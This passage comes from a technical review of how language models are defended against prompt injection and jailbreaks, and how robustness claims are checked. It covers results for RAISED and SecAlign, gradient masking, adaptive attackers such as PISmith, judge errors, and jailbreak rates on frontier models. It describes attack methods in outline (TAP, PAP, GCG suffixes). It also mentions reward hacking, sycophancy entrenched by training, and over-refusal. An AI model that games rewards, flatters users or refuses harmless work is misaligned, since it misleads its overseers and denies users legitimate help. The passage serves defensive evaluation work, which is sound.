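| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, before | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 19.6 | 17.6 |
| SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, before | 88.7 | 80.0 | 5.8 | 66.7 | 64.8 | 4.2 |
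| SecAlign++ | 88.7 | 84.2 | 1.9 | 70.0 | 67.0 | 1.5 |
| RAISED | 87.3 | 84.1 | 0.9 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 0.1 |

On Gemma, RAISED and SecAlign++ stop about the same share of attacks, but RAISED preserves much more of the model's ability to finish tasks. On Nemotron, RAISED's main advantage is security. Qwen, which was already resistant, completes slightly more tasks with SecAlign++ and resists slightly more attacks with RAISED.

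A defence can also lower the attack success rate by removing information the agent needs. PromptGuard 2, a filter that deletes any tool output it classifies as an injection, lowered the rate on Gemma in AgentDojo from 39.5% to 16.1%. But the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%, because the filter deleted useful content along with the injection.

SecAlign++ used half as many training examples as RAISED, and none of them involved tools. Training Nemotron with SecAlign++ for twice as long lowered its attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.7%, close to RAISED's. It also reduced the share of short programming problems that Nemotron solved from 64.6% to 13.4%.

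In a separate experiment, Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma with different losses on Glaive, a public set of tool-use conversations, and on their own recordings. The results help distinguish the effect of the loss from that of the data.

| Data and loss | AgentDojo: tasks completed | Attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive, fixed answers | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
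| Glaive, DPO | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive, self-distillation | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Own recordings, DPO | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Own recordings, self-distillation | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Better data helped about as much as the better loss. On AgentDyn, DPO on the model's own recordings did as well as self-distillation on Glaive. When the researchers stopped steering the scenarios towards legitimate guidance, the share of tasks completed fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn. The recordings therefore helped mostly because of what they contained, rather than because the model had written them. A developer who wants to keep SecAlign's loss could still benefit from adding scenarios with legitimate guidance.

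All these attacks are fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, but in most runs its attacker never earned a reward and so had nothing to learn from. They say they do not count this as evidence of robustness. Meta SecAlign failed against PISmith, so RAISED's low rates may not hold against an attacker that adapts to it.

Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to images, recordings and videos in *Erase the Injected Region*. They show the teacher the input with the injected part blanked out, and report that almost no fixed attacks succeed against the trained student.

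### Choosing the answers and the injections

RAISED's teacher writes the answers, so the developer can compute the teacher's probabilities once and store them. For each model, the 256 most likely tokens at every position in 10,000 recordings take up about 15 GB, and computing them took less than an hour on eight parallel workers. But the student is trained only on answers that stay on the user's task throughout, so its training never covers what to do after it has begun to obey an injection.

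SecOPD covers such situations because it trains the student on its own lapses, but the student has to generate new answers throughout training. The teacher's scores may also become less informative after a lapse. Once the student has generated most of a sentence about the season after autumn, even a teacher whose input contained no injection would give the word "winter" a high probability. Most of the correction therefore has to come where the unwanted sentence begins.

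No experiment has compared training on stored recordings with training on student-written answers using the same model, data and attacks. For jailbreaks, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that consistency training also works when the student writes the answers. An agent developer could train on stored recordings first and then add a shorter round with student-written answers, but no one has tested whether combining them helps.

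The evidence is clearer on whether to train on full probabilities or written answers. In a controlled test on Gemma, Dhouib and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model on 500 ordinary questions. It was 0.044 after training on fixed answers, 0.029 after DPO, and 0.001 after self-distillation. They don't claim that this divergence causes the loss of usefulness, but self-distillation, which had the lowest divergence, also preserved the most completed tasks.

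Injections need to vary in position as well as wording. If they always come at the end of the data, the student can learn to discount the end, as some of Howe and colleagues' classifiers apparently did. SecOPD uses a simple mixture of injections, yet its model withstood most of a trained attacker's attempts. RAISED's injections are more varied, with human-sounding requests, imitation system notices and freer forms placed anywhere in a tool output. Adding an attacker that trains against the current student would restore the missing inner step but take much more computation.

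### Learning the teacher's mistakes

The student learns to respond to an attacked input as the teacher responds to the clean version, including the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher picks the wrong tool or invents a fact on a clean input, the loss rewards the student for doing the same under attack. The teacher's ability on clean inputs also limits the student's performance in practice. Nemotron completed only 48.5% of AgentDojo's tasks before any defence, so a student that imitated it perfectly would still fail about half of them.

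Filtering can remove some errors before training. Dhouib and colleagues kept only recordings that passed the task's own test, and Irpan and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. Without such a filter, consistency training could make a model answer harmful requests more consistently. But a filter catches only the faults it tests for, and an agent can complete a task while disclosing more than it should.

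*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested the problem on models deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Consistency training reduced some faults, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. But it made others worse, especially sycophancy.

This finding is compatible with Irpan and colleagues' results because the models started out differently. Their models usually answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, so the clean answers were good ones to copy. A model that is sycophantic on every version of a prompt has no good answer to copy, and consistency training can only strengthen its sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used artificial faults and relied on language models for much of the judging, so the size of the effect in ordinary models is uncertain. It recommends correcting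 faults like sycophancy before consistency training and attacking the model again afterwards, particularly if the model's size has changed.

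## Checking that a robustness gain is real

A low attack success rate may mean that the model resists attack, that the attack got stuck, or that the judge missed harmful replies. The checks below help to tell these cases apart, but they assume that the developer has said exactly what the model should resist. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model that states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An experiment can refute a specific claim such as "resists suffixes of up to 20 tokens from an attacker who has the weights", while "robust to jailbreaks" is so broad that any single success refutes it.

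A successful attack outside the threat model doesn't refute a robustness claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because developers can't count on keeping a method secret.

### Rule out gradient masking

Gradient masking, which made defensive distillation look strong, is common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Their paper lists five signs of masking. The defences were for images, so the last column of the table adapts each test to text.

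| Sign of masking | Why it is suspicious | Test on text |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | The longer search has probably got stuck | Attack the embeddings with one step, then with many |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can | Compare word swaps chosen with and without the gradient |
| Attacks without limits succeed less than 100% of the time | Some input must fool the model if every change is allowed | Remove the limit on the embedding perturbation |
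| Random sampling succeeds where gradient attacks fail | A working gradient should beat guessing | Try random suffixes of the same length |
| A larger perturbation set doesn't raise the success rate | The larger set contains the smaller one | Allow more edited words or a longer suffix |

Comparing black-box and white-box attacks is fair only if both can change the prompt in the same ways. Against the R2D2 model, for example, the black-box attack TAP succeeded far more often than the gradient-guided GCG. But TAP rewrites the whole request while GCG only adds a suffix, so the gap is better evidence of narrow training than of gradient masking. A fairer test would compare GCG with a gradient-free search for suffixes of the same length.

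Athalye and colleagues found no masking in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training for images, but some adversarial training for text causes it. Raina and colleagues tested one such method, DDi-AT, which rescales its weight updates and makes the classifier almost 100% confident in every answer. Under a word-swapping attack, the classifier's accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 20.4% for an undefended one. After recalibration, its accuracy under attack was only 23.1%, so nearly all the gain had come from masking.

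Ordinary recalibration can fail to expose a false robustness gain when a model has too little confidence. When Raina and colleagues flattened an undefended model's probabilities, its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, and recalibration barely lowered it. Choosing the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered accuracy to 22.0%. A report on a text classifier should therefore include at least ordinary recalibration, and preferably a temperature search too.

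### Test attacks unlike those used in training

A model can learn to resist the attack it was trained on while remaining vulnerable to others. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with only the training attack is likely to overestimate robustness, even if that attack was the strongest available before training, because training has changed which attack is strongest.

The test attacks should differ in what they change. For a chat model, a reasonable set would include an added suffix, a reworded request, a translation and an attack spread over several turns. Two versions of the same gradient search count as one attack. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a transfer test, which checks whether adversarial inputs made on a similar undefended model work on the defended one. This test helps detect gradient masking because it doesn't need the defended model's gradient.

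The report should list the attacks used in training and those used in testing, with a separate score for each. If the training attacks almost never succeed but the others succeed nearly as often as before, that is a clear warning sign. The test should also use harmful requests and attack-prompt generators that the model did not encounter in training. DAT's best result, for instance, came against prompts from the same kind of generator that had produced its training data.

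### Require an adaptive test

In an adaptive test, the attacker considers why existing attacks might fail against the defence and changes them accordingly. This requires access to the complete system, including any filters. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without such a test to be of very little use, because existing attacks were tuned against earlier models. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of the published defences they examined failed under adaptive attack, although the original papers had reported low attack success rates.

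A defence can do much worse against an attacker trained against it than against fixed attacks. Meta SecAlign, for example, stopped most fixed prompt injections but very few from PISmith, which was trained against it. A report that includes only published attacks with their default settings hasn't passed this check, however many attacks it lists.

A failed adaptive attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack works elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the attack on the same model without the defence, and on a defence that others have already broken. They also suggest doubling the number of steps, because if the success rate then rises, the original attack stopped too early. Dhouib and colleagues were similarly cautious and didn't count their failed PISmith runs as evidence for RAISED.

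A defence's developers have little incentive to break it, so a test by outsiders is more convincing. Outsiders need the code and the exact model. Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild the defences they studied, which took five times as long as the evaluation.

### Allow repeated attempts and report the worst case

Chat models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. If a request succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. A useful report gives the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, or as many as the threat model allows.

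Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare attack success rates that aren't comparable. For example, a rate after one attempt isn't comparable to a rate after 100. Before accepting that one defence is better than another, a reader should check that both were tested with the same requests, number of attempts and judge.

The report should then give the worst-case attack success rate, which counts an attack as successful on a request if any of the attacks tried works. An average across attacks can hide one that usually works, as it did for MixAT. Xu and colleagues also point out that an attack with a high success rate may not reproduce consistently, so a small difference between two defences needs several runs to confirm it.

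### Check the judge against people

A judge's precision is the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful replies that it flags. Low recall matters more than low precision for a claim that a model is robust, because each harmful reply the judge misses makes the model look safer.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the verdicts of automated judges with human votes on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models used as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst of them missed 94% of the harmful replies.

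Adding a refusal sentence to the start of an otherwise unchanged harmful reply reversed these three judges' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. This matters especially for refusal training, which teaches a model to begin with such sentences. A model that refuses in its first line and then complies could get an excellent score.

If people have labelled a sample of replies from the defended model, a reader can correct for both errors:

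$$\text{harmful share}=\text{flagged share}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If a judge flags 10% of single replies, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3, the estimated harmful share is 30%. Gao recommends correcting for precision, but that alone would lower the rate from 10% to 9% and make the defence look even better.

False alarms become the larger problem when the attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200, a model that never misbehaves will appear to fail on 99% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this pattern with best-of-N, which looked like the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after correction for the judge's precision.

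The study's human labellers read 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The study's counts imply that only 22% were harmful, although the paper prints the percentages the other way round. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these replies. The sample left out the plain refusals that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, so the result shows that judges are unreliable on difficult replies but is weaker evidence of their overall accuracy. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. Having people read several flagged replies for each request would help more.

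A judge's errors can also change which model looks safest. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven open models and scored the replies in two ways. A rule counted an attack as successful unless the reply was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. A language model sorted the same replies by content, labelling harmful and partly harmful ones separately. The table gives the attack success rates for four of the models.

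| Model | Rule | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

In Niloy and Rahaman's comparison of seven models, Llama 3.1 8B was the easiest to break according to a rule that detects refusals, but the hardest when only fully harmful replies counted. This was partly because the rule recognised refusals with straight apostrophes but not curly ones. Of the 102 attacks on Llama 3.1 that the rule counted as successful, at least 49 had produced refusals with curly apostrophes. The researchers hadn't yet validated either scoring method against human labels, so their results don't establish a ranking of the models.

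### Check the sample size

No successes in 40 cases doesn't mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, known as a one-sided 95% bound:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of 40 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is about 7%. For 100 cases it is 3%, and a developer who wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 cases with no successes. CAPO's score of zero against GCG on Phi-3-Mini came from 40 requests, as did the results for WARDEN.

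Repeated attempts don't enlarge the sample in this sense. A test with 1,000 attempts at each of 40 requests still covers only 40 requests. The bound also applies only to the attack the researchers ran and to requests like those they tested.

Differences between models need the same care. Niloy and Rahaman tested a defence that paraphrases the prompt before the model reads it. On Mistral 7B, successful attacks rose from 10 to 12 out of 20, a difference they rightly describe as too small to support a strong claim.

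### Measure over-refusal and ordinary ability on new data

Prompts used to measure over-refusal must be kept out of training. Models with circuit breakers, for example, scored well on XSTest after being trained on it. Tests of ordinary ability should use the same chat format that users will use, because some models refuse harmless questions only in that format.

A small test can miss over-refusal too. Niloy and Rahaman's paraphrase defence blocked none of ten harmless prompts, but the true rate at which it blocks them could still be as high as 26%. Their most effective defence, a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests, cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral 7B. They didn't measure how many harmless requests it made the model refuse, so a reader can't tell whether the defence is worth using.

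The acceptable rate of over-refusal depends on how common attacks are. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of ordinary accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are rare and their consequences mild. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a defence makes the model refuse an extra 5% of harmless requests. The model would then refuse about 500 more harmless requests for every attack the defence could stop. A developer can't estimate that 5% from XSTest, because its prompts are meant to look suspicious and ordinary requests seldom do. The developer has to measure refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic as well.

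### Two specimen reports

Both of these reports are invented. The first should fail:

> The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model on GCG suffixes. On 40 HarmBench requests, GCG's success rate fell from 62% to 0%, according to a language-model judge. The model's MMLU score did not change.

The training may have worked, but a reader can hardly tell from the developers' report. The only attack tested was the one used in training, and the developers ran no adaptive test. Even for GCG, the result is consistent with a success rate of up to 7%. Nobody checked the judge, and the model may now refuse many harmless requests.

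The second report should pass:

The developers claim that their model, which they trained on perturbed embeddings, resists single-turn jailbreaks in English from an attacker who has the weights. An outside team tested it on 600 new requests with five attacks, including one they designed against this defence, and allowed 100 attempts per attack. Before this training, every attack succeeded on at least 80% of requests. The worst-case success rate fell from 99% to 21%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 24%. Gradient attacks beat random search, and doubling their steps raised the success rate by less than one point. People checked the judge on 400 of the defended model's replies and found a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90. Compliance with new borderline prompts fell from 93% to 91%, refusals of ordinary requests stayed below 0.5%, and scores on new tasks fell by half a point.

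The second report passes because its evidence supports the claimed improvement, but its model still fails on about one request in five and so may not be safe enough for a given use. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating any such checklist as proof, since a useless defence could satisfy every item on theirs.

### How current frontier models stand

Tests of the strongest commercial models usually measure a complete system, which may combine several kinds of safety training with filters. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models this way on 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

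All three models were tested against TAP and PAP, a simpler attack that rewrites a request once using a persuasion tactic and doesn't adapt to the model's replies. The last two rows include only the prompts that the model answered at all.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP success | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAP success | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks, pooled | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
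| Share of TAP attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, answered prompts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| PAP success, answered prompts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The systems withstood most attacks, and fixed disguises such as ciphers almost never worked against the two models tested against them. Adaptive attacks still succeeded often enough to matter for a service with many users. The pooled rate averages the two methods, so it understates how often an attacker who can use both would succeed. That worst-case rate lies between the higher of the two rates and their sum, which is 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1.

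The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the least resistant of the three. With so many requests, chance can't explain the gap from Fable 5, but part of it may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two.

These figures don't measure how much adversarial training contributed. Under TAP, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 mostly disappears when unanswered prompts are left out, and an outside tester can't tell whether the model or a separate filter caused the missing answers. The system card that a developer publishes with a new model has the same limitation if its figures describe the deployed system. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, the developer would have to test two versions of the model that differ only in that training, with the filters switched off.

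### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

A developer may reasonably argue that a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks take more effort, even if it can still be broken, particularly for a public service. An attacker who needs thousands of similar queries is also more likely to attract the provider's attention, as Raina and colleagues note about one of their own methods. But the developer needs evidence that attacks take more effort, and a lower success rate at one fixed attack budget doesn't provide it.

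Better evidence would be a curve of success rate against the attacker's budget, in queries, computing time or money, for the best adaptive attack available. Comparing the curves for the defended and undefended models shows how much more budget the attacker needs to reach the same success rate, for example 100 times as much. If the defended model's curve levels off early, the attack may have missed inputs that would work. To check for this, the developer can plot the success rate against the size of the permitted change to the input. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending this second curve until attacks succeed every time.

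A defence that raises the cost of an attack also has to make the attacker pay that cost repeatedly. Suppose a defence raises the cost of finding a working jailbreak from 2 cents to $20. If the attacker can reuse the same prompt for 1,000 requests, the average cost is still 2 cents per request. An evaluation of the defence should therefore report how often a successful prompt works on new requests, and for how long.

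By this standard, the evidence on frontier models is mixed. TAP failed on most requests, and further refinement helped little. But the jailbreaks that worked usually took only one or two refinement steps by an openly available model, with no human expert. Averaging the effort across requests would hide this difference, so developers should report how many requests can still be broken with little effort.
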